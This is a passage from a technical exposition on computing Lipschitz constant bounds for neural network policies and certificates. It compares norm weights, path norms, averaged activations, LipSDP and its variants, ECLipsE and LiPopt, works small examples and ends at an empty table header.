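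A neuron's norm weight measures how much it can affect the output, relative to the most influential neuron in its layer. A unit change in the first hidden neuron moves the output by at most half as much as a unit change in the second, so the first neuron's norm weight is $\tfrac12$. With these weights, a unit increase in $x_1$ counts as a change of 3 in the hidden layer instead of 5.

Lowering a neuron's norm weight reduces the operator norm of the matrix before it, but beyond some point it raises the operator norm of the matrix after it. Algorithm 1 chooses the smallest norm weight that keeps the later matrix's operator norm at $K_k$.

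### The same number as a sum over paths

The result of Algorithm 1 has a simple closed form. The following derivation uses only the algorithm from Badings and colleagues, but the derivation itself is not theirs.

Multiply the norm weights of layer $k$ by all the factors that the algorithm has found so far, and write the result as a row vector $r^k = K_{k+1} \cdots K_n\, w^k$. At the output, $r^n$ consists of ones. In step 3 the algorithm divides by $K_k$, and this definition multiplies by $K_k$ again, so the two cancel and leave

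$$r^{k-1} = r^k\,|A_k|,$$

where $|A_k|$ is the matrix $A_k$ with all entries made positive. Repeating this down to the inputs gives $r^0 = (1, \dots, 1)\,|A_n| \cdots |A_1|$. By definition, $r^0$ is also the final bound times $w^0$. The largest entry of $w^0$ is 1, so the bound is the largest entry of $r^0$:

$$K_1 K_2 \cdots K_n = \big\|\,|A_n| \cdots |A_1|\,\big\|_1.$$

In the example, the product is

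$$|A_2|\,|A_1| = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its largest entry is 6. The closed form also works if a neuron has no effect on the output at all, in which case the algorithm would give it a norm weight of zero and the formula for the operator norm would divide by zero.

Multiplying out the matrices gives one term for each path through the network. In the example, the absolute weights of the two paths from $x_1$ add up to 6, and those of the two paths from $x_2$ add up to $1 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 2 = 3$. A network with two inputs, three hidden layers of 128 neurons and one output has about 4.2 million paths. Multiplying a row vector by one matrix after another avoids listing them and uses each weight only once.

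Sums of this kind, called path norms, were in use long before 2024. *Hidden Synergy* (2024) credits the idea to a 2015 paper by Neyshabur and colleagues. The 1-path-norm adds up all entries of $|A_n| \cdots |A_1|$, which gives 9 in the example. It bounds the Lipschitz constant when the input is measured in the infinity-norm and the output in the 1-norm. *Efficient Proximal Mapping of the 1-path-norm of Shallow Networks* derives this bound as an improvement on the layer product for networks with one hidden layer. Algorithm 1's bound differs only in taking the largest column sum instead of adding all the column sums, because it measures the input in the 1-norm.

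*Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators* (Combettes and Pesquet, 2019) proves a version that covers both cases. It allows any input norm that doesn't depend on the signs of the entries, and a weighted $p$-norm on the output. If both norms are the ordinary 1-norm, its bound equals the output of Algorithm 1. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) credits a related bound for fully connected networks without biases to Neyshabur (2017) and Furusho (2020). Its own proof handles each neuron after the neurons that feed it, so the network doesn't have to be a simple stack of layers.

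So we could have computed the value 6 without norm weights. The weights are still useful because we can combine them with averaged activations, as shown below.

### What does "optimal" mean here?

Badings and colleagues prove that no other choice of norm weights gives a smaller product. Suppose someone picks different weights $\tilde w$, with the same output weights and again a largest input weight of 1, and gets the bound $\tilde L$. The operator norm is a maximum over columns, so for every single column $j$

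$$\|A_k\|_{\tilde w}\;\tilde w^{k-1}_j \ge \sum_i \tilde w^k_i\,|(A_k)_{ij}|.$$

Applying this to one matrix after another, starting from the output, gives $\tilde L\,\tilde w^0_j \ge r^0_j$ for every input $j$. Algorithm 1, whose bound is $L$, reaches equality, so $\tilde L\,\tilde w^0_j \ge L\,w^0_j$. At least one input has $w^0_j = 1$, and $\tilde w^0_j \le 1$ for that input, so $\tilde L \ge L$.

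The bound of Algorithm 1 is never larger than the layer product, because setting every norm weight to 1 is allowed and gives the layer product. But the theorem compares only products of weighted operator norms with fixed output weights, so a different formula can give a smaller bound. In the example, the exact constant is 4, not 6.

Norm weights help when the neurons in a layer differ in their influence. If all columns of each matrix have the same absolute sum, every norm weight is 1 and the bound equals the layer product. Norm weights don't help with signs, because the formula replaces every entry by its absolute value. This loses nothing when all entries are non-negative, since $|A_n| \cdots |A_1|$ then equals $A_n \cdots A_1$, and the bound is exact if some input turns all neurons on. Combettes and Pesquet show that the Lipschitz constant of the network without activations is also valid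 for networks with negative entries if all paths that end at the same output have the same sign.

### A separate bound for each input

The vector $(6, 3)$ contains more information than its maximum. Each entry is the sum of the absolute weights of all paths from one input, so it bounds the slope along that input's axis. In the example, the slope is at most 6 along $x_1$ and at most 3 along $x_2$.

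This is useful on a grid of square cells. If a cell has half-width $h$, each coordinate differs from the centre by at most $h$, so the output differs by at most $6h + 3h = 9h$. With only the constant 6, a verifier has to multiply it by the 1-norm distance to a corner, $2h$, so it needs a margin of $12h$. With the layer product, the margin is $20h$. The 9 is the 1-path-norm from above and is also a valid infinity-norm constant for the network.

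The same approach extends to the closed loop, although Badings and colleagues use a single number $K$ for the whole map. Let the row vector $v$ contain the slope bounds of the certificate and the matrix $P$ those of the policy. Let $F$ and $G$ bound the absolute partial derivatives of the dynamics with respect to the state and the action. The slopes of the closed loop are then at most the entries of

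$$v\,(F + G P).$$

For example, suppose the small network is the certificate for the linear benchmark, and the policy's slopes are at most 2.56 and 1.28 along the two axes. The closed loop then has slopes of at most 16.8 and 8.3, so a cell needs a margin of about $25h$. The single constant is $6\,(1 + 0.95 \cdot 2.56) = 20.6$, which gives a margin of $41h$. With separate slopes, the cells could be about 1.6 times as wide, which reduces the number of cells in two dimensions by nearly two thirds.

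Norm weights on the inputs also describe a region of input changes. The changes with $6|\Delta x_1| + 3|\Delta x_2| \le 6$ form a diamond that reaches 1 along the first axis and 2 along the second, and each moves the output by at most 6. The layer product guarantees this limit only for a diamond that reaches 0.6 along both axes. Anisotropic certification, which proves robustness for regions that extend further in some directions than in others, uses a similar idea. Badings and colleagues point out that it doesn't include an algorithm for finding optimal weights.

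### Half identity, half absolute value

The path sum still ignores the cancellation between positive and negative contributions. Combettes and Pesquet developed a method that recovers some of this loss. It uses the fact that ReLU is half the identity plus half the absolute value:

$$\max(0, z) = \tfrac12 z + \tfrac12 |z|.$$

An activation function is averaged if it is half the identity plus half some function with Lipschitz constant 1. ReLU is averaged because it equals $z/2 + |z|/2$, and the identity and the absolute value both have Lipschitz constant 1. The two halves add up to $z$ when $z$ is positive and cancel when $z$ is negative.

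Inserting this into a network with one hidden layer splits the network into two parts:

$$A_2 \max(0, A_1x + b_1) + b_2 = \tfrac12 A_2(A_1x + b_1) + \tfrac12 A_2|A_1x + b_1| + b_2.$$

The part with the identity is a linear map with the matrix $A_2A_1$, so its constant is $\tfrac12\|A_2A_1\|$. Multiplying the matrices before taking the norm lets positive and negative contributions cancel. In the other part, the absolute value stands between the matrices, so only the product of their norms is available. The rule for sums then gives

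$$L \le \tfrac12\big(\|A_2A_1\| + \|A_2\|\,\|A_1\|\big).$$

Since $\|A_2A_1\|$ is never larger than $\|A_2\|\,\|A_1\|$, this is at most the layer product. It is also at least half the layer product.

Combettes and Pesquet work mainly with the 2-norm. Badings and colleagues extend the formula to weighted 1-norms, so that both techniques work together. In the example, $A_2A_1 = (2\;\;1)$ has an ordinary 1-norm of 2. With input weights 1 and $\tfrac12$, its weighted norm is also 2, because $2/1$ and $1/\tfrac12$ both equal 2.

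| Method | Calculation | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer product | $5 \cdot 2$ | 10 |
| Weighted norms | $3 \cdot 2$ | 6 |
| Averaged activations | $\tfrac12(2 + 5 \cdot 2)$ | 6 |
| Both | $\tfrac12(2 + 3 \cdot 2)$ | 4 |

The combined bound of 4 is the exact constant, and the paths explain why. Along $x_1$, the positive paths add up to 4 and the negative ones to $-2$. The sum of their absolute values is 6 and their actual sum is 2. The average of 6 and 2 is 4, the larger of the two groups. In general, if the positive paths from an input add up to $a$ and the negative paths to $-b$, then

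$$\tfrac12\big(|a - b| + (a + b)\big) = \max(a, b).$$

For a network with one hidden layer and one output, this is the steepest slope that any combination of neurons could produce along that axis. The bound is exact if the worst combination occurs at some input, as it does here.

The bounds often allow for combinations of active neurons that no input produces. For the dead-zone controller from the previous section, whose two neurons are never on together, all four methods in the table give a bound of 2, twice the exact constant. None of them uses the biases, which determine where each neuron switches on.

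Applying the average to each input separately gives slopes of at most 4 and 2 in the example. A square cell then needs a margin of $6h$, compared with $8h$ using the single constant 4 and $5h$ using the exact infinity-norm constant.

### When the norm weights get in the way

Algorithm 1 finds the best norm weights for a product of operator norms, but these aren't always best for the averaged formula. A small example, again not from Badings and colleagues, shows this:

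$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ -3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here both hidden neurons have norm weight 1, and the two inputs have norm weights 1 and $\tfrac12$. The product of the matrices is $A_2A_1 = (0\;\;3)$. Its weighted norm is $3/\tfrac12 = 6$, so the combined bound is $\tfrac12(6 + 6) = 6$. Averaging without norm weights gives a tighter bound, $\tfrac12(3 + 6) = 4.5$, because the weight of $\tfrac12$ doubles the slope for the second input, which wasn't what made the bound loose.

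A simple remedy is to reset the input weights to 1 after the algorithm finishes. This can't increase any norm in the formula, because the input weights appear only as divisors and none is above 1. The result is still a bound in the ordinary 1-norm, and for this network it is 4.5. Averaging for each input separately gives a tighter bound. The paths from $x_1$ have weights $+3$ and $-3$, and the only path from $x_2$ with a non-zero weight has weight $+3$, so both slopes are at most 3. With zero biases, 3 is the exact constant.

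### More than one hidden layer

In a deeper network, the split applies at every hidden layer. Start at the last one. The identity half merges the last two matrices into one, which leaves a network with one matrix fewer. The other half separates the last matrix from the rest and contributes its norm as a factor. Splitting the remaining hidden layers in the same way eventually leaves only norms of matrices. For three weight matrices, the result is

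$$L \le \tfrac14\big(\|A_3A_2A_1\| + \|A_3A_2\|\,\|A_1\| + \|A_3\|\,\|A_2A_1\| + \|A_3\|\,\|A_2\|\,\|A_1\|\big).$$

With $n$ weight matrices, there are $n - 1$ places where the chain $A_n \cdots A_1$ can be cut. The general formula averages over all $2^{n-1}$ ways of cutting it:

$$L \le \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S} \prod_{\ell=1}^{r+1} \big\|A_{k_\ell} \cdots A_{k_{\ell-1}+1}\big\|_w.$$

The sum runs over all sets $S = \{k_1 < \dots < k_r\}$ of hidden layers at which to cut, including the empty set, with $k_0 = 0$ and $k_{r+1} = n$. The norms can be weighted or unweighted.

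Every term lies between the norm of the uncut chain and the product of the separate norms. The average always includes the fully cut term, so for fixed norm weights, averaging reduces the bound by a factor of at most $2^{n-1}$. For the networks of Badings and colleagues, which have four weight matrices, the maximum factor is 8.

Combettes and Pesquet tested the formula in the 2-norm on 1,000 random networks with 8 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 6 neurons, and 3 outputs. Their bound averaged 67% of the layer product and was 51% in the best case. They also computed the largest norm over all 65,536 conceivable activation patterns, which averaged 45% of the layer product. Averaging therefore achieved somewhat more than half the reduction of a full search, with a tiny fraction of the computation.

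The layer product in the 1-norm is looser for wider networks, so these methods can tighten it more. For the random network at the end of the previous section, with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, the layer product is roughly 8,000. A rough calculation with the typical sizes of Gaussian sums gives about 1,700 for weighted norms and about 400 for weighted norms combined with averaged activations. Most of the improvement from weighting the norms comes from the output matrix, whose largest entry is about 3.5 times its average entry in absolute value. The layer product in the 2-norm, about 140, is still smaller for this untrained network.

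The argument about positive and negative paths also works at any depth. Each path contributes its full weight if all its neurons are on and nothing otherwise, so the slope along an input lies between the sum of its negative paths and the sum of its positive ones. For a single output, this bounds each slope by the corresponding entry of

$$\tfrac12\big(|A_n \cdots A_1| + |A_n| \cdots |A_1|\big).$$

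With more than one hidden layer, this bound can be larger or smaller than the one from the general formula. For the random network it is about 850, twice the combined bound, because it is never less than half the path sum.

### Cost

Algorithm 1 is about as fast as evaluating the network once. Averaging takes longer because the number of terms doubles with every additional layer. However, many terms contain the same factors. Combettes and Pesquet give a recursion that avoids listing them. If $\theta_k$ is the bound for the first $k$ matrices, then for ReLU

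$$\theta_k = \frac{\|A_k \cdots A_1\|}{2^{k-1}} + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \frac{\theta_i\,\|A_k \cdots A_{i+1}\|}{2^{k-i}}.$$

In the example, $\theta_1 = 3$ and $\theta_2 = \tfrac22 + \tfrac{3 \cdot 2}{2} = 4$. The recursion only regroups the terms of the sum, so it also works with weighted norms. It needs one norm for every unbroken stretch of the chain:

| Weight matrices | Terms in the sum | Different norms |
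| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 | 512 | 55 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 210 |

With four weight matrices, even the full sum has few terms. The largest computation is multiplying the two matrices between the hidden layers. With 128 neurons per layer, this takes about 2.1 million multiplications, compared with about 33,000 for Algorithm 1.

### Which activations qualify?

An activation can be written as half the identity plus half a function with Lipschitz constant 1 exactly when its slope always lies between 0 and 1, as it does for ReLU, tanh, the sigmoid and softplus. A certificate network can also have a softplus on its output. The formula leaves it out because an activation after the last matrix can't increase the constant.

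Combettes and Pesquet allow other proportions. An activation $R$ is $\alpha$-averaged if

$$R = (1 - \alpha)\,\text{Id} + \alpha Q$$

for the identity $\text{Id}$ and some $Q$ with Lipschitz constant 1. This holds when the slope of $R$ lies between $1 - 2\alpha$ and 1. The formula for one hidden layer becomes

$$L \le (1-\alpha)\,\|A_2A_1\| + \alpha\,\|A_2\|\,\|A_1\|,$$

so a smaller $\alpha$ gives a better bound.

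| Activation | Smallest $\alpha$ |
| --- | --- |
| Leaky ReLU with slope 0.1 for negative inputs | 0.45 |
| ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, softplus | 0.5 |
| Swish, scaled by 10/11 | 0.546 |
| Gaussian, $e^{-x^2}$ | 0.93 |
| Sine, absolute value | 1 |

With leaky ReLU, the combined bound for the example is $0.55 \cdot 2 + 0.45 \cdot 6 = 3.8$, which is again exact. For the sine and the absolute value, the formula reduces to the product of the norms, so averaging doesn't tighten the bound. Scaling Swish reduces its Lipschitz constant to 1, and the next weight matrix is scaled up to compensate. Badings and colleagues use only $\alpha = \tfrac12$, for simplicity.

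The path sum also requires the activation to act on each neuron separately. Combettes and Pesquet construct a network with positive weight matrices whose activation mixes two neurons. It reflects the pair, applies tanh to each entry, and reflects the pair back. Two inputs very close to each other have outputs 58.18 times as far apart, which exceeds the 2-norm of the product of the weight matrices, 54.72. That norm would be a valid Lipschitz constant if the activation acted on each neuron separately. The averaged formula in the 2-norm still holds for this network and gives 60.50, compared with 66.29 for the layer product.

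## What do optimisation-based bounds offer, and do they apply to the 1-norm?

Norm weights and averaged activations give a bound by a fixed formula. A solver can instead search for the smallest bound that follows from the weights and the limits on the activations' slopes. The best-known solver-based methods compute constants in the 2-norm or the infinity-norm. These can be converted to the 1-norm, but adapting the optimisation problem to the 1-norm often gives a tighter bound.

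### One inequality for each neuron

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced LipSDP, which replaces every activation function by an inequality. Compare a network at two inputs, and let $\Delta z$ be the change in what one neuron receives and $\Delta y$ the change in what it returns. If the activation's slope always lies between 0 and 1, then $\Delta y$ has the same sign as $\Delta z$ and is no larger, so

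$$\Delta y\,(\Delta z - \Delta y) \ge 0.$$

For slopes between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the inequality becomes $(\Delta y - \alpha\Delta z)(\beta\Delta z - \Delta y) \ge 0$.

Take a network $g$ with one hidden layer and weight matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$. If the input changes by $\Delta x$, the hidden neurons receive $\Delta z = A_1\Delta x$ and the output changes by $\Delta g = A_2\Delta y$. LipSDP gives each neuron a multiplier $t_i \ge 0$ and looks for the smallest $\rho$ such that

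$$\|\Delta g\|_2^2 + 2\sum_i t_i\,\Delta y_i(\Delta z_i - \Delta y_i) \le \rho\,\|\Delta x\|_2^2$$

for all vectors $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$. In the real network the sum is never negative, so leaving it out gives $\|\Delta g\|_2 \le \sqrt\rho\,\|\Delta x\|_2$. This makes $\sqrt\rho$ a Lipschitz bound in the 2-norm.

Everything in this condition is quadratic in $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$, so a matrix can express it:

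$$\begin{pmatrix} -\rho I & A_1^\top T \\ T A_1 & -2T + A_2^\top A_2 \end{pmatrix} \preceq 0.$$

Here $T$ is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers, $I$ is the identity matrix with one row per input, $\top$ marks a transpose, and $\preceq 0$ means the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. For fixed weights, the matrix is linear in $\rho$ and $T$, so minimising $\rho$ is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem for which solvers can find the global minimum.

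For the small network with $A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -1 \\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$ and $A_2 = (1\;\;2)$, we can solve the program by hand. The multipliers $t_1 = 1$ and $t_2 = 6.8$ allow $\rho = 17$, because

$$17\|\Delta x\|_2^2 - (\Delta g)^2 - 2\,\Delta y_1(\Delta z_1 - \Delta y_1) - 13.6\,\Delta y_2(\Delta z_2 - \Delta y_2) = 17\,\|\Delta x - c\|_2^2 + 4.16\,\Delta y_2^2,$$

where $c = A_1^\top T\Delta y/17$. The right side can't be negative. The bound is $\sqrt{17} \approx 4.12$, which is the exact 2-norm constant of this network. In the same norm, the layer product is 9.62 and averaged activations give 5.93.

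The biases don't appear in the matrix, so LipSDP can't use the fact that two neurons are never on together. For the dead-zone controller from earlier, it returns 2 instead of the exact constant 1.

### Variants and computing times

With more hidden layers, the matrix has a row for every input and every hidden neuron, so a policy with two inputs and three hidden layers of 128 neurons gives 386 rows. LipSDP-Neuron uses a separate multiplier for each neuron. LipSDP-Layer is faster because all neurons in a layer share a multiplier, but its bound is looser (5.68 in the example).

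Fazlyab and colleagues timed both on a 9-core computer with 16 GB of memory:

| Hidden layers | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 layer of 500 | 5.2 s | 2.9 s |
| 1 layer of 1,000 | 28 s | 18 s |
| 1 layer of 3,000 | 735 s | 473 s |
| 5 layers of 100 | 20 s | 3.4 s |
| 500 layers of 100, split up | 708 s | 216 s |

For the last row, they cut the network into pieces of five layers, bounded each piece separately, and multiplied the results. This loses some accuracy at every cut, for the same reason the layer product does. *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024) points out that splitting a network this way helps with deep networks but not with wide layers.

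On networks with five hidden layers trained on handwritten digits, LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than averaged activations. Fazlyab and colleagues conclude that its bounds almost coincide with the true constants, because they are close to $\|A_n \cdots A_1\|_2$, the constant of the network without activations. But that number can exceed the exact constant. For the dead-zone controller, it is 2 and the exact constant is 1. It is a lower limit on the bound from any method that uses only the weights and the fact that slopes lie between 0 and 1, since such a method can't rule out that all slopes are 1 at once. So the experiment shows that LipSDP's bounds are nearly as tight as this information allows. A method that also uses the biases might give tighter ones.

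### An error in the original method

The original paper had a third variant, LipSDP-Network, which was supposed to be the most accurate. It added multipliers for pairs of neurons, based on the claim that

$$(\Delta y_1 - \Delta y_2)\big((\Delta z_1 - \Delta z_2) - (\Delta y_1 - \Delta y_2)\big) \ge 0$$

for any two neurons with the same activation function. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, showed that the claim is false. Suppose that the input of one ReLU neuron rises from $-1.5$ to 0 and that of another from 0 to 1. Then $\Delta z_1 - \Delta z_2 = 0.5$. The first neuron stays at 0 and the second rises to 1, so $\Delta y_1 - \Delta y_2 = -1$. The left side is $-1 \cdot 1.5 = -1.5$.

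They also built a network for which the variant fails completely. It has one input, two tanh neurons and one output:

$$g(x) = -\tanh(-x - 1) + \tanh(-x + 1) - 0.5.$$

Between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$ this is close to the cosine, so its Lipschitz constant is about 1. Both neurons receive the same change, so $\Delta z_1 - \Delta z_2 = 0$, and the false inequality then forces $\Delta y_1 = \Delta y_2$. This would mean the output doesn't change, so the program accepts any positive $\rho$, however small. The output does change, because the biases put the two neurons on parts of the tanh curve with different slopes.

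A verifier that used this variant could have accepted a constant close to zero for a policy with slope 1, and any proof that relied on that constant would have been invalid. The amended version of the LipSDP paper allows only a diagonal $T$. Older copies and software may still contain the pairwise terms, which users can rule out by checking that $T$ is diagonal.

### Making it scale

Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, used the fact that most entries of the large matrix are zero. A neuron shares non-zero entries only with neurons in its own layer and the layers next to it, so these entries form a chain of overlapping blocks, one for each pair of neighbouring layers. A theorem about matrices with this pattern, known as chordal sparsity, lets the solver replace the large constraint with one smaller constraint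 per block without changing the optimum.

For the policy with 386 rows, the blocks have 130, 256 and 256 rows, so the saving is modest. The method is meant for deep networks, and on 50 random networks with 5 to 50 layers and 10 to 50 neurons per layer, it clearly outperformed LipSDP beyond about 20 layers. Xue and colleagues also offered a setting that connects more neurons to get tighter bounds. They later noted in a footnote that, because of the counterexample, only the setting without these connections generally gives a valid constant.

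LipDiff (2024) turns the constraint into a penalty on the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. Ordinary gradient methods can then minimise the bound on a graphics card, without a semidefinite solver. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that this eigenvalue problem has the same optimum as LipSDP, but LipDiff may not reach it in practice. In a comparison in *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024), LipDiff ran on two A100 processors, yet its bounds were 10 to 100 times the layer product on moderately large networks and 10,000 to a million times on networks with 50 layers.

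Xu and Sivaranjani propose going through the network layer by layer. Let the diagonal matrix $\Lambda_k$ hold the multipliers of layer $k$, scaled a little differently from $T$. Starting with $M_0 = I$, they compute

$$M_k = \Lambda_k - \tfrac14\,\Lambda_k A_k M_{k-1}^{-1} A_k^\top \Lambda_k$$

for each hidden layer. If every $M_k$ has only positive eigenvalues, the bound for the network is

$$L = \sqrt{\|A_n M_{n-1}^{-1} A_n^\top\|_2}.$$

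This is an exact reformulation of LipSDP. The approximation comes from choosing the multipliers one layer at a time. At each layer, ECLipsE solves a small semidefinite program that minimises $\|A_{k+1}M_k^{-1}A_{k+1}^\top\|_2$ without considering later layers. With a single hidden layer there is only one choice, so ECLipsE gives the same bound as LipSDP.

ECLipsE-Fast doesn't need a solver. It sets all multipliers in a layer to

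$$\lambda_k = \frac{2}{\|A_k M_{k-1}^{-1} A_k^\top\|_2}.$$

For the small network this gives 6.94. The formula also limits how much ECLipsE-Fast can improve on the 2-norm layer product. With this $\lambda_k$, every eigenvalue of $M_k^{-1}$ lies between half of $\|A_k M_{k-1}^{-1} A_k^\top\|_2$ and the full norm, so each hidden layer reduces $L$ by a factor between 1 and $\sqrt2$ relative to that product. With three hidden layers, the bound is never larger than the layer product and at best 2.8 times smaller.

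According to Xu and Sivaranjani, the computation for $h$ hidden layers of $N$ neurons grows like $h^4N^4$ for LipSDP, $hN^4$ for ECLipsE and $hN^3$ for ECLipsE-Fast. In their tests on random networks with 80 neurons per layer, LipSDP-Neuron did not finish within 15 minutes at 30 layers, and LipSDP-Layer failed at 50. Both new algorithms handled 100 layers, with bounds close to those of the LipSDP variants they approximate. Both scale less well with width than with depth. With 50 layers, ECLipsE exceeded a 30-minute limit at 300 neurons per layer, while ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds at 1,000.

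They also tested digit classifiers with three weight matrices and 100 to 400 neurons per layer, and all the methods gave very similar bounds. For such a network, the ECLipsE-Fast bound is at least half the layer product, so the LipSDP bound can't have been far below half either. The extra computation of a semidefinite program may therefore improve the bound little on shallow trained networks.

The comparison with averaged activations is less clear. Xu and Sivaranjani found that Combettes and Pesquet's averaging method gave the most accurate bounds on their smaller random networks, but Fazlyab and colleagues found LipSDP-Neuron tighter on trained networks. Both papers describe the averaging method as exponentially slow in the number of layers, and it hit the time limit beyond 20 layers. The slowness is probably due to the software they used, since the recursion from the previous section avoids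 the exponential growth.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work still uses LipSDP as the standard for accuracy and aims to approach that accuracy with less computation. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) derives a family of closed formulas that includes ECLipsE-Fast as a special case and improves on it, but concludes that the trade-off between speed and tightness needs more work. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) allows different slope limits for each neuron and can bound the effect of selected inputs on selected outputs.

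In 2026, *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* describes semidefinite programming as a leading efficient method for verifying Lipschitz constants, and a review by Luo and colleagues presents LipSDP as the convex relaxation for this purpose. The September 2026 work on feedback systems bases its stability conditions on the eigenvalue form and on ECLipsE, which it describes as nearly as tight as LipSDP. So the main change since 2019 is that these methods can handle larger networks. For networks as small as those in policy verification, the original LipSDP is still a good choice.

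### Getting a 1-norm constant from LipSDP

Under the conversion rules from the first section, LipSDP's bound on a certificate holds in the 1-norm without change, but its bound on a policy with $m$ actions must be multiplied by $\sqrt m$.

The general conversion formula from Fazlyab and colleagues doesn't give a valid upper bound here. With the 1-norm on both sides, it multiplies the 2-norm constant by $\sqrt{m/d}$ for $d$ inputs. In the example this gives $4.12/\sqrt2 = 2.92$, which is below the exact constant. The formula wrongly divides by $\sqrt d$ because it applies an inequality between norms in the wrong direction. The robust certificates of Wang, Wu and Singh contain the same mistake.

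For a scalar function of $d$ inputs, even the exact 2-norm constant can overestimate the 1-norm constant by a factor of up to $\sqrt d$, which is 1.4 for a pendulum and 2 for a system with four state variables. Running LipSDP once for each input avoids this loss. The 1-norm constant of a scalar function is its steepest slope along any axis, so we can keep one column of $A_1$ at a time and take the largest of the $d$ bounds. ECLipsE-Gen-Local supports this selection directly. In the example, the multipliers 1 and 8 give a bound of 4 on the slope along $x_1$, and a similar calculation gives 2 along $x_2$. The larger bound, 4, is the exact 1-norm constant.

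These are the same two numbers that averaged activations gave for each input separately, and this match holds in general for one hidden layer and one output. If the positive paths from an input add up to $a$ and the negative ones to $-b$, LipSDP's bound for that input is exactly $\max(a, b)$. It can't be lower, because LipSDP's inequalities allow the neurons on the positive paths to be on while all others are off, and likewise for those on the negative paths. And if $a \ge b$, setting each neuron's multiplier to $a\,v_i^2/|c_i|$ proves the bound $a$, where $v_i$ is the neuron's output weight and $c_i$ the weight of its path. (This derivation is not from the cited papers.) With one hidden layer, a verifier can therefore get LipSDP's 1-norm bound by adding up products of weights, without a solver. The semidefinite program can give a different bound only when there are two or more hidden layers.

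For a policy with several actions, bounding signed sums of the outputs can also improve on the factor $\sqrt m$. The 1-norm of an output change is the largest value of $\pm\Delta g_1 \pm \dots \pm \Delta g_m$ over all choices of signs. Each choice defines a single-output network whose Lipschitz constant LipSDP can bound, and the largest of these bounds is a 1-norm constant for the policy. This constant is never more than $\sqrt m$ times the original bound. Flipping all the signs leaves a bound unchanged, so two actions need two semidefinite programs and three actions need four.

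*Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) mentions a 2022 extension of LipSDP that measures inputs in the infinity-norm and outputs in the 1-norm. The extension's bounds are valid in the 1-norm without a conversion factor, but they can be up to $d$ times too large.

### The gradient as a polynomial

Latorre and colleagues take a different route with their method LiPopt. They treat the slope of every activation as a variable $s_i$ between 0 and 1. By the chain rule, the gradient of a scalar network is a polynomial in these variables. For the small network it is

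$$(4s_1 - 2s_2,\; -s_1 + 2s_2).$$

The largest norm this expression can reach is a Lipschitz bound. LiPopt adds one variable per input to make the norm part of a polynomial $p$, then searches for an upper bound $\lambda$ on $p$.

To prove that $\lambda - p$ is never negative, it writes $\lambda - p$ as a sum of products of the factors $s_i$ and $1 - s_i$ with non-negative coefficients. For example, the first entry of the gradient is at most 4 because

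$$4 - (4s_1 - 2s_2) = 4(1 - s_1) + 2s_2,$$

and neither term on the right can be negative. Matching the coefficients on both sides gives linear equations, so a linear program can find the smallest $\lambda$ for which such a sum exists. Products with more factors can prove smaller values of $\lambda$. As the permitted degree grows, the bound converges to the true maximum of the polynomial.

That maximum can still exceed the exact constant, because LiPopt lets the slopes vary independently. Like LipSDP, it would return at least 2 for the dead-zone controller.

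The linear programs grow quickly with the degree. For one hidden layer of 100 neurons and images with 784 pixels, Latorre and colleagues count 1.5 million unknown coefficients at degree 2 and 930 million at degree 3. They reduce this number by leaving out products of neurons that aren't connected, which works best for networks with few non-zero weights. They also describe a semidefinite alternative, which replaces each product of two variables with an entry of a matrix that must have no negative eigenvalue. For a network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, this alternative first needs 16,384 extra variables for the products of slopes from different layers.

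Their experiments measure input changes in the infinity-norm. For a digit classifier with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, they removed 95% of the weights and bounded the score of a single digit:

| Method | Bound |
| --- | --- |
| Largest gradient at 50,000 random inputs (not a valid bound) | 84.2 |
| LiPopt, degree 4 | 88.3 |
| LiPopt, degree 3 | 94.6 |
| Semidefinite alternative | 98.8 |
| Layer product | 691.5 |

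The exact constant is at least 84.2, so LiPopt's best bound is at most 5% too large, while the layer product is about eight times too large. The comparison leaves out LipSDP because converting its result to the infinity-norm multiplies it by $\sqrt{784} = 28$. Converting to the 1-norm adds no such factor for a scalar function, so this experiment doesn't count against LipSDP in policy verification.

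### A hierarchy for ReLU

LiPopt's theory assumes differentiable activations, which leaves out ReLU. Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, describe ReLU's slope exactly. If a neuron receives $z$, its slope $s$ satisfies

$$s(s-1) = 0, \qquad \left(s - \tfrac12\right)z \ge 0.$$

The equation forces $s$ to be 0 or 1, and the inequality allows 1 only if $z \ge 0$ and 0 only if $z \le 0$. Since $z$ depends on the input and the biases, the optimisation problem now includes information that LipSDP and LiPopt don't use. For the dead-zone controller, both slopes could be 1 only if $x \ge 1$ and $x \le -1$, which is impossible, so the maximum is the exact constant, 1.

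This exact problem is as hard as computing the constant itself. Chen and colleagues therefore relax it to a series of semidefinite programs, known as Lasserre's hierarchy, whose bounds get tighter as the programs grow. They use a cheaper version that applies the large constraints only to small groups of variables. They ran it on a laptop, also for the infinity-norm, with inputs limited to a box that reaches 10 in each direction:

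| Network | Method | Bound | Time | Sampled lower limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
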